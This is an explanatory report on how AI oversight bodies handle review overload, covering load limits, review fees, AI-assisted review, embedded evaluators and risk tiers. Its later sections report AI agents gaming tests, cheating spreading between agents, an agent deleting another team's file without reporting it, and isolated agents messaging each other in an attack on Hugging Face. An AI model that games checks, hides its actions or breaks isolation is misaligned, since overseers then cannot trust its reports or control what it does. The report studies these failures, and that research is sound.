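When cutting is not enough, an organisation can slow the arrival of new cases. This is easiest when the cases come from its own AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk tier and time period. If requests exceed the limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

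Suppose two reviewers can each handle 50 approval requests a day, and the company's agents send 130. If low-priority agents send 60 of those, pausing half of those agents brings the total down to 100. The company loses the work that the paused agents would have done.

Slowing agents down works because many of them stop while they wait for permission. Twenty such agents can have at most twenty requests in the queue, however slow the reviewers are. This limit no longer holds if agents can start other agents, so the company also needs a cap on how many run at once.

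Pausing agents postpones their work unless somebody cancels it. If the paused agents would have sent 30 requests a day, restarting them after five days could bring 150 requests at once, so the company should restart them gradually. Managers whose agents are on hold have a reason to argue that the agents' requests are too minor for human review. The framework allows automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions, so a company could appear to meet its load limit by moving more actions into that category. Nobody seems to have tested whether load limits reduce harm.

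### Charging those who submit most

A regulator cannot pause outside developers, but it can make heavy use of its reviewers more expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that this matters most when work grows by a steady percentage each year. If capacity stays fixed,

years until overload = ln(capacity / current load) / ln(1 + annual growth)

| Utilisation now | Years until overload at 30% growth | At 15% growth |
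|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 40%, after doubling the staff | 3.5 | 6.6 |

Doubling the staff delays overload by 2.6 years at 30% annual growth. The paper concludes that hiring only postpones overload, while slower growth changes how fast it approaches. But for a team already at 80% of capacity, doubling the staff delays overload longer than halving the growth rate does. Slowing growth helps more when a team still has plenty of slack.

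*Flow-by-Flow* proposes charging for the expected review load, which a clerk or a simple program can estimate by counting features of the submission. A patent application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references takes far more work to review than one with three claims and ten pages. An AI regulator could count the tools an agent can use or the decisions it can make without approval. Nobody has to judge the content, so setting the charge takes no expert time. The regulator also caps the load it admits, and anyone who wants to exceed the cap has to wait longer.

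In 2026 the preprint server arXiv adopted a simpler limit of two papers a month per submitter, after AI-assisted writing had contributed to a surge in submissions. Load can also jump within a month. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

In simulations with assumed growth rates, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. This advantage usually disappeared if the proposal's effect on submissions faded within about six years.

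This charge is meant to reduce the work, unlike drug user fees, which pay for more reviewers. Its main weakness is that rich companies can pay it without changing what they do. Developers might also bundle ten agents into one submission, or leave out useful documents to make a file look simpler. Scoring several features at once makes both harder. A regulator should not charge for incident reports or complaints, because it needs them to find problems in systems already in use.

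A company can do something similar internally by giving each product team a yearly allowance of review hours. A team that wants more would have to wait or lend the reviewers some of its own engineers.

### When AI assistance steadies the queue

AI can draft test reports or a first set of findings for a person to check. Bartolucci and Vivo work out when this can rescue an overloaded team. The human time for a case with AI assistance is

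t(AI) = hours of checking + chance that an error escapes × hours of repair

Let t(manual) be the human time without AI, λ the number of new cases a week, C the reviewer hours available a week and x the share of cases that use AI. An average case takes (1 − x) × t(manual) + x × t(AI) hours. The queue is stable if the work arriving each week is less than C:

λ × [t(manual) − x × (t(manual) − t(AI))] < C

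If AI saves time, so that t(AI) is less than t(manual), solving for x gives

x > [λ × t(manual) − C] / [λ × (t(manual) − t(AI))]

The fraction divides the weekly overload in hours by the time the team would save if every case used AI. If the overload is larger than that saving, even using AI on every case will not eliminate the overload.

In the researchers' example, described earlier, AI cuts the mean human time per task from one hour to 0.85 hours. Checking takes half an hour, and 15% of outputs contain an error that escapes the check and later needs repair, which implies that a repair takes about 2 hours 20 minutes. If a reviewer with 40 hours a week receives 44 such tasks, doing them all without AI would take four hours too many. Using AI on every task would save 6.6 hours, so the reviewer needs to use it on at least 61% of them to eliminate the overload.

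| Share of tasks using AI | Hours needed a week | Utilisation | Mean wait in working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.0 | 110% | Grows without limit |
| 50% | 40.7 | 102% | Grows without limit |
| 65% | 39.7 | 99% | 109 |
| 80% | 38.7 | 97% | 26 |
| 100% | 37.4 | 94% | 14 |

A team that tried AI on half its tasks would still see its backlog grow and might give up on a tool that could have helped. Crossing the threshold doesn't make waits short. With 48 tasks a week, the reviewer would be overloaded even if the team used AI on every task.

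The result is sensitive to errors. If the share that escapes rises from 15% to 21%, almost all of the saving disappears, and above about 21.4% AI makes the overload worse. The AI's drafting speed makes no difference because only human time counts.

If product teams fix all the escaped errors, the reviewer records half an hour per task and utilisation of 55%. These figures overstate the saving for the whole organisation because they leave out the time product teams spend on the fixes.

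The condition also has to hold for whichever skill is scarce. Suppose a manual review takes 48 minutes of a junior reviewer's time and 12 minutes of a senior's. If an AI drafts the review instead, only a senior can check the draft, which takes 30 minutes. Total time falls, but the senior's load more than doubles. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI may relieve one layer of staff and overload another.

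Another risk of using AI to judge other AI systems is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the system it examines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns that people can lose the skills they need for oversight, and recommends reserving a share of decisions for humans. Tools that search and summarise agents' records are a safer place to start than tools that decide whether a system passes.

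Regulators may need AI to keep up with the companies they supervise. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to carry out evaluations, compile transparency reports and prepare incident disclosures cheaply. They propose that some rules take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. This would spare developers much of the cost, but if reports are cheap to produce, regulators could receive more than they can read. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore want regulators to automate their own work too. A legislature could also delay such a rule until the regulator has shown it can handle the expected volume.

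### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

The amount of human review an AI system needs depends partly on whether it can signal which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 39.2% and 29.6% figures cited earlier, measured this by giving 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence.

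The researchers then set a confidence threshold for each system. Answers above it went through automatically, and answers below it went to a human. The reliability of the combined process is

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of human review

The researchers chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. No clinicians took part, and the researchers assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of cases right.

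| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to review | Reliability with review | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Out of 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would send 96 more to human reviewers than Sonnet 5 would, adding 48 hours of work at half an hour per case. The difference comes from the confidence scores. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 gave the higher score to the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Based on the reliability figures, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

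The thresholds had to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, to leave a margin for error. A manager picking cases at random would have had to send nearly half of each system's answers for review to reach that level. The confidence scores therefore saved human reviewers a lot of work on Sonnet 5's answers and less on GPT-5.4's.

A low review rate can be misleading. GLM-5.2 had one, but its measured reliability was so close to the target, though above it, that the true figure could be below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so the researchers found no workable threshold except reviewing everything.

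Comparing systems at a single target can also be unfair. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen had better confidence scores. But Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

The results depend on the assumed quality of human review. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 81% of the time, which tired reviewers might not manage. Since reviewers get at most 90% right, sending them more cases cannot raise reliability above 90%. Every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review to reach even 85% reliability.

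A manager may save more time by choosing a system with better warning signals than by choosing one that is slightly more accurate. The same applies to the automated checks that decide which alerts a safety team sees. But a system's stated confidence is a weak safeguard if the system deliberately hides its failures. READY's basic reliability measure also counts every error equally.

### Borrowing reviewers from outside

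Outside reviewers can add skills that a team lacks, and they can start sooner than new staff who must first be recruited and trained. The 250 staff lent to the neglected thrift district offer some evidence that borrowing reviewers can work. But they supplied nearly 30 person-years of work in six weeks, and they were experienced supervisors of the same kind of institution.

AI companies have begun to admit outside specialists on a smaller scale. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

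In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

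There is a strong case for evaluators working inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from a company's own use of a model before release. An outsider with a week of access to the finished model is unlikely to detect either kind of problem.

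How much the assessors can see is in dispute. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the work and calls the partners credible.

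Redaction rights can protect trade secrets and security details, but they also let the company under review influence what the public learns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states whether any redacted information was important to its conclusions. Apollo Research has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Both practices help readers judge a report, but readers still cannot check the missing evidence.

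Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its examiners away, an AI company decides whom to invite, what they may examine and whether to renew a pilot. An assessor that wants to return therefore has a reason to be tactful.

More companies will soon be looking for the same kind of people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with President Trump in September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no set date to finish their work, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract.

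If each of the six companies wanted a permanent team the size of Apollo's, they would need 36 specialists in total, as many people as the AI Office's safety unit had in July. Hiring from such a small pool may move reviewers from one queue to another without adding any. Companies may also rely on the same assessors, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with METR. Two companies with an emergency in the same week could then need the same people, and a blind spot in one assessor's methods could affect several companies.

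Embedded assessors may not shorten the existing queue at all. Apollo's team at OpenAI is investigating its own questions, and OpenAI's staff will have to answer the team's requests and deal with its findings. On the staffing assumptions used earlier, six people working for four months would have about 1,800 hours for cases, enough for only two deep reviews. Work that gives a fresh view of the company's methods is valuable for other reasons, but a manager who wants relief should ask outsiders to take over specific cases, preferably ones that need a skill the team is short of.

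### What happens to systems nobody reviews

If these remedies are not enough, reviewers will never get to some systems, and holding those systems until review amounts to banning them. Someone has to decide whether to release them, hold them, or release them with restrictions.

Suppose two unreviewed systems would each produce benefits worth 10 units a week at full release. The expected harm is 15 units a week for the riskier one and 2 for the safer one. Removing their most dangerous permissions, such as the ability to make payments, would preserve 60% of each system's benefit and cut its expected harm by 90%.

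| Default | Risky system: benefit − harm | Safer system: benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Release to 5% of users | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Release without dangerous permissions | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best for the safer system, and removing permissions is best for the risky one. Limiting the number of users is never the best choice here, because it reduces benefit and harm in the same proportion. It does let the team learn from a small release before many people are at risk. But rare flaws may take a long time to appear. If a flaw affects one use in 10,000 and the system has 500 uses a week, the first case will take about 20 weeks to appear on average.

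A hold makes sense when the harm could be severe and irreversible. It should specify which internal uses it covers, because the company can still use a model internally while its release is on hold. Long holds can lead people to work around the queue, for instance by presenting a new product as a minor update.

Organisations already use both holds and restrictions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they cannot predict. The usual solution is to limit an agent's actions until it fits a conventional assessment, which rules out some of its most useful work. Restrictions also need enforcement, because a product team that can restore a dangerous permission without telling anyone can turn a restricted release into a full one.

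The most capable models are mostly released by default, since neither the AI Office nor the White House accord requires approval first. Inside a company, release can become the default without anyone choosing it, because busy reviewers let more cases through unchecked as their queue grows. A written default for each risk tier would at least make someone responsible for that decision. The lowest tier needs particular care, because a dangerous system placed there by mistake would go into full use without any review.

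## Serious failures in systems rated low-risk

Teams use risk tiers to save reviewer hours by giving the systems rated safest little or no review. This works well if those systems seldom fail and do little damage when they do, but less well if there are thousands of them or if a failure in one can affect something more important. A team therefore needs to know how the harm from separate failures combines to decide how much attention its lowest tier deserves.

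### How failures combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good, such as flood protection, is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other rules, including one in which the total equals the smallest contribution. In his best-known example, each citizen of a low-lying island builds the dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so

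protection for everyone = height of the lowest dike

and raising any other dike achieves nothing. By analogy, a weakest-link failure is one in which the least safe system in a group decides the outcome for the whole group.

Suppose 200 of a company's AI tools can read the same customer database. A thief would need 500 hours to break in through the best-defended tool but only five hours through the weakest. Even if reviewers spend months making the best-defended tool twice as hard to attack, the thief can still get in through the weakest one in five hours.

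Hirshleifer's rule is less strict when tools leak data by accident. Every tool's risk then counts, though the least safe tools count most. Cornes (2007) treats the rule as the extreme end of a range of "weaker-link" cases, and accidental leaks resemble those cases.

For AI oversight, it helps to separate three situations:

| How harm combines | Example | What decides the total |
|---|---|---|
| It adds up | Chatbots that sometimes give bad medical advice | The number of failures and the cost of each |
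| Any one failure is enough | Tools that can all read one confidential database | Whether at least one tool fails |
| It spreads | Agents that copy each other's work | Where the failure starts and how many systems it reaches |

### One risky system against 200 safer ones

Suppose a regulator's high tier contains one system with a 10% chance of a serious failure this year. Its low tier contains 200 systems with a 0.5% chance each, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one low-tier failure is

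1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 = 63%

For harms that add up, the expected number of failures matters more than this chance. That number is 200 × 0.005 = 1 in the low tier and 0.1 in the high tier. In the table, one high-tier failure has a harm of 1.

| Cost of a low-tier failure | Expected loss, low tier | Expected loss, high tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

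If every failure is equally harmful, the low tier causes ten times as much total harm as the high tier. But if a low-tier failure does only a hundredth as much harm as a high-tier one, the high tier causes ten times as much in total, and the regulator is right to concentrate on it.

As under the c-mu rule, the best use of review hours depends on how much harm each hour prevents, so greater total harm in the low tier does not by itself justify moving hours there. Suppose a review halves the risk in both tiers but takes 800 hours for the high-tier system and 20 for a low-tier one. If failures in both tiers are equally harmful, an hour in the low tier prevents twice as much harm. If a low-tier failure is only a fifth as harmful as a high-tier one, the low tier still causes twice the total harm, but an hour prevents more harm in the high tier. A 20-hour check probably removes less than half the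 risk, which would strengthen the case for the high tier.

The answer changes when one failure in any system is enough to cause the full damage. Suppose all 201 systems can expose the same database, with the same damage whichever one does it. The chance of exposure in a given year is 67%. Making the high-tier system perfectly safe would lower it only to 63%, because in most years a low-tier system would expose the data anyway. Halving the risk of every low-tier system would lower it to 45%. Removing access that tools don't need would be quicker. If only 20 of the low-tier tools kept access, the chance of exposure would fall to 19% without any reviews.

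Harm that spreads between systems can also reverse the ranking. Suppose again that a low-tier failure causes a loss of only 0.01, but has a one-in-five chance of making the high-tier system fail too. The low tier's expected loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.2, roughly twice the loss that the high-tier system causes on its own. A score that counts only each system's direct harm would leave out the added loss.

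These calculations assume that systems fail independently. If all 200 low-tier systems use the same model, they could fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance each year that all of them fail and a 99.5% chance that none do. The expected number of failures is still one a year, but the regulator would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures in a decade. A long period without failures in a tier of similar systems is therefore weak evidence that the tier is safe.

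### Three failures outside AI

When a lightly supervised company causes a disaster, the cause may be its tier, or the regulator may have scored the company wrongly, given it too few examination hours or failed to act on what examiners found. Each mistake needs a different remedy, and the three cases below involve different combinations of these mistakes.

| Case | Tier | Score | Hours | Follow-up |
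|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Out of date as the bank grew | Too favourable until August 2022 | Dedicated team staffed late | Too weak |
| Northern Rock | Lightest regime | Underestimated the chance of failure | Too few people | Too weak |
| Eye-drop factory | No approval needed before sale | Probably not the problem | None before the outbreak | Began after patients fell ill |

#### Silicon Valley Bank

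The Federal Reserve supervises banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets as regional banks and assigns larger banks a dedicated year-round team. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had more than $100 billion by December 2020 and expected to keep growing, but the Fed was late in staffing its team, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*. The Fed's inspector general found that regional supervisors had not adapted their approach to the bank's growth and complexity, and that the handover to the large-bank group was ineffective (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

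SVB's scores were also too favourable. Supervisors began raising problems with its governance and risk management in 2018, but they rated its management "Satisfactory-2" that year and the next two, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The large-bank team recognised the weakness in late 2021 and lowered the governance rating in August 2022, seven months before the bank failed.

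More supervisory hours might have corrected SVB's scores sooner, but supervisors did not press the bank hard enough to fix problems they had already found. The Federal Reserve (2023) listed this among the four main conclusions of its review. The bank's tier also gave it lower capital and liquidity requirements. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's judgement that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

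The large-bank team had been supervising SVB for more than a year when it failed, so SVB is a poor example of a serious failure in a low tier. It is a better example of harm spreading between banks. Two days after SVB closed, regulators closed Signature Bank and guaranteed all deposits at both. Size is a reasonable guide to the damage a bank's failure would do, and it was one reason for moving supervisory hours to large banks after 2008, but SVB's size did not indicate how quickly fear could spread to other banks' depositors.

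#### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, needed emergency support from the Bank of England in September 2007. About 18 months earlier, a panel at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, had decided that Northern Rock merited the lightest supervision. The panel lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

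The longer gap probably made little difference, because on a two-year schedule the next major review would have been due around March 2008, six months after the rescue. The bank needed more attention between reviews than it got. According to *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008), the FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had not followed up rigorously with the bank's managers on how changing markets threatened its business model. Too few people supervised the bank, and line managers did not adequately check their work. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that key meetings went unrecorded.

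The FSA rated firms by both the impact of a failure and its likelihood. It considered Northern Rock a high-impact firm, but its panel underestimated the likelihood of failure. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it relaxes supervision of a widely used model from a developer with a good record because nothing has gone wrong so far.

#### Contaminated eye drops

In December 2022, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began investigating an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant infections linked to artificial tears. The outbreak affected more than 80 patients, killed four and caused at least 14 cases of vision loss (FDA, 2024). The FDA had never inspected the Indian factory that made the drops. When inspectors arrived in late February 2023, they found about a dozen problems, including a lack of measures to keep the product sterile (Perrone, 2023, *FDA finds sterility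 issues at factory that manufactured eyedrops*).

The factory did not get an early inspection because of the kind of product it made. According to Fortune (2023), the FDA typically inspects a factory before it approves a prescription drug made there. Many over-the-counter eye drops need no such approval, so they can go on sale without an inspection. Their risk tier was too low, because a contaminated eye drop can blind someone whether or not a doctor prescribed it.

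The FDA's scoring method for routine inspections was probably not at fault, since never-inspected factories go on the list whatever their score. But listing a factory does not protect patients until an inspector visits it. The FDA suspended most foreign inspections in 2020 during the pandemic, which may have contributed to the delay.

The outbreak led the FDA to visit another Indian eye-drop factory for the first time, and a second recall followed. These two cases don't show how common the problem is, because the FDA did not choose either factory at random.

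### AI products outside the high tier

Most companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, count as limited-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act mainly requires their providers to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers such chatbots, alleging that one had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

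Most of the harm from companion chatbots comes from small risks to many users. If a chatbot with 10 million users seriously harms one in a million of them each year, that is ten people a year. The Act's tiers do not account for the number of users. A quick check is also unlikely to find the problem, because a harmful relationship may take months of conversation to develop. Moving companion chatbots to a higher tier would therefore help only if reviewers also examined long conversations, including ones with vulnerable users.

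"Nudification" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nude images, are a simpler case because no reviewer had to discover the danger; the harmful use was the product's purpose. The AI Act originally required labels on AI-generated images of real people but did not ban these apps. Legislators added a ban through an amendment in July 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force, and the European Commission announced that the ban started to apply on 2 December. More hours of review would not have corrected the mistake, because the apps were in the wrong risk tier.

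The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved some of the most capable systems in development. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills when they attacked. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

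A released model of that capability would almost certainly belong to the AI Act's top tier. The agents fell outside that tier because the Act exempts testing before release. The attack is therefore evidence against starting oversight at release, but it is little evidence on whether capability is a good basis for tiers. More checks on low-tier products would not have prevented the attack. An internal safety team could have treated the test as a high-risk use, since the agents were practising attacks.

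### Cheating rates within one company's range

Rating a model by its developer's reputation can mislead regulators and customers, as the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the tracker in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look complete instead of doing it properly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

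Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
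| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A reviewer who tested Neon and assumed that Google's other models were similar would have greatly underestimated how often Flash cheated. Companies often choose Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, for routine work, which a risk-tiering system based on use would tend to rate as low-risk.

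Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate might be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's. The gap between the two Gemini models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so cheating rates in everyday work could be very different. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

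Tiers based on training compute may not pick up a model's tendency to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers attributed the behaviour to training methods. A more capable model can still do more harm when it cheats, because it can get past more safeguards.

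A quick check can also miss the problem. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. If reviewers give low-tier systems only easy tests, they may clear a model that behaves well until honest methods stop working. The same research suggests a remedy that needs few review hours. Simple changes to the task environment closed off shortcuts and cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without lowering the models' success at the tasks.

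A model's ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models did well in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with a 94% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. A single safety score would hide these differences, so a team should rank an email agent mainly by its resistance to hidden instructions and an unsupervised coding agent mainly by how often it cheats.

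### Cheating that spreads between agents

Gray Swan's rates describe agents tested on their own scenarios. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions not to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

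The table gives the main results, which come mostly from one OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team or shared record | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

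This agent cheated 7% of the time when tested alone, so a reviewer might put it in a low-risk tier. In a team that had accepted one cheat, it nearly always cheated. The risk depends on what the agent can read and which other agents it works with, and testing it alone doesn't measure those effects.

In the last row, the AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. The c-mu rule assumes that a completed review ends the harm, but here the harm continued after the reviewer correctly identified the problem. A team that catches a cheat should therefore both reject it and remove it from the shared record.

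Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, leaving 191 free to choose. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose over three more rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 57 agents per network. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Seeing neighbours cheat may not explain all of the increase, since agents in a separate experiment also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail.

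Warnings from honest agents kept the rate in the networks at 12%. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to two after a second warning. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. A quick correction is therefore more useful than a thorough one that arrives after the automated check has approved the work.

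Two results suggest limits to how far cheating spreads. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks might therefore be an easy way to contain much of the problem.

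Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) found something similar in a small software project that contained an earlier cheat marked as approved. None of 200 runs with two smaller Claude models copied it. But none of the 80 runs that had the old cheat in their code removed it, so it stayed there for the next agent to find. Even with no copying in those 80 runs, the true rate in that setting could be as high as about 4%. Mawer's result is consistent with Vaid's, because Vaid found the effect mainly in other companies' models.

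Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating can also spread, and agents can report it, without an experimenter's help, though the evidence here is a single episode. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

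Most of these cheats did no damage outside the test. They matter for tiers because they show that a system's risk can change when the systems around it change. A safety team could handle this by reviewing connected agents as one case and basing its tier on the most sensitive system any of them can affect.

### The case for tiers

Most failures can come from the low tier even if the risk scores are accurate. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 low-tier systems with a 0.5% chance of failing and 20 high-tier systems with a 10% chance. It should expect five low-tier failures and two high-tier ones, so about 71% of the expected failures are in systems rated low-risk. Each high-tier system is still 20 times as likely to fail, so a list of low-tier failures does not show that the systems were ranked badly.

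Disasters are also a selected sample. Investigators study the bank that failed and the factory that made people ill, but not the thousands of lightly supervised firms that caused no trouble. An eye doctor who called for changes after the eye-drop outbreak still described such cases as "very rare instances".

Hindsight makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. An examiner who had doubts about 50 banks in 2006 could not have known that Northern Rock was the one to pursue. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the SVB reviewers already knew which facts had turned out to matter. *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* (Varma) makes a similar objection to the FSA's published findings. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that the regulator's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision was not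 good enough but said it was "impossible to judge" whether this affected the outcome.

Weaker systems also often do limited harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to classify them. Of 3,607 reports, 79% describe negligible or minor harm, 17% significant harm and 3.4% severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of tasks that went well is unknown, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from them. However, they suggest that a typical agent failure does little harm.

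The few severe cases could still account for most of the harm. If each step up in severity is ten times as harmful, the 121 severe reports account for about 61% of the total harm. The case for tiers therefore depends on whether reviewers can tell in advance which systems could cause severe harm. Limited permissions are better evidence than a good record that a system cannot cause severe harm. An agent that can only draft text for a person to check has little opportunity to delete a company's files, however badly it behaves.

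The best quantitative evidence for risk tiers comes from bank supervision. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that extra examiner hours greatly reduced severe stress at the worst-rated banks and had almost no effect on it at the best-rated ones. This makes it hard to argue for spreading hours evenly, but it does not justify giving an AI system no review at all, because the estimates are average effects at banks that already received some supervision.

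### Data that could settle the question

To compare tiers, a regulator would need to know how many systems were in each one, how long it followed them, how many failed and how much harm each failure caused. It should record each system's tier and score at a fixed time before the failure, such as a year, because using only the latest scores would make its ranking look better than it was. SVB was still rated satisfactory a year before it failed, but by August 2022 its ratings reflected known problems.

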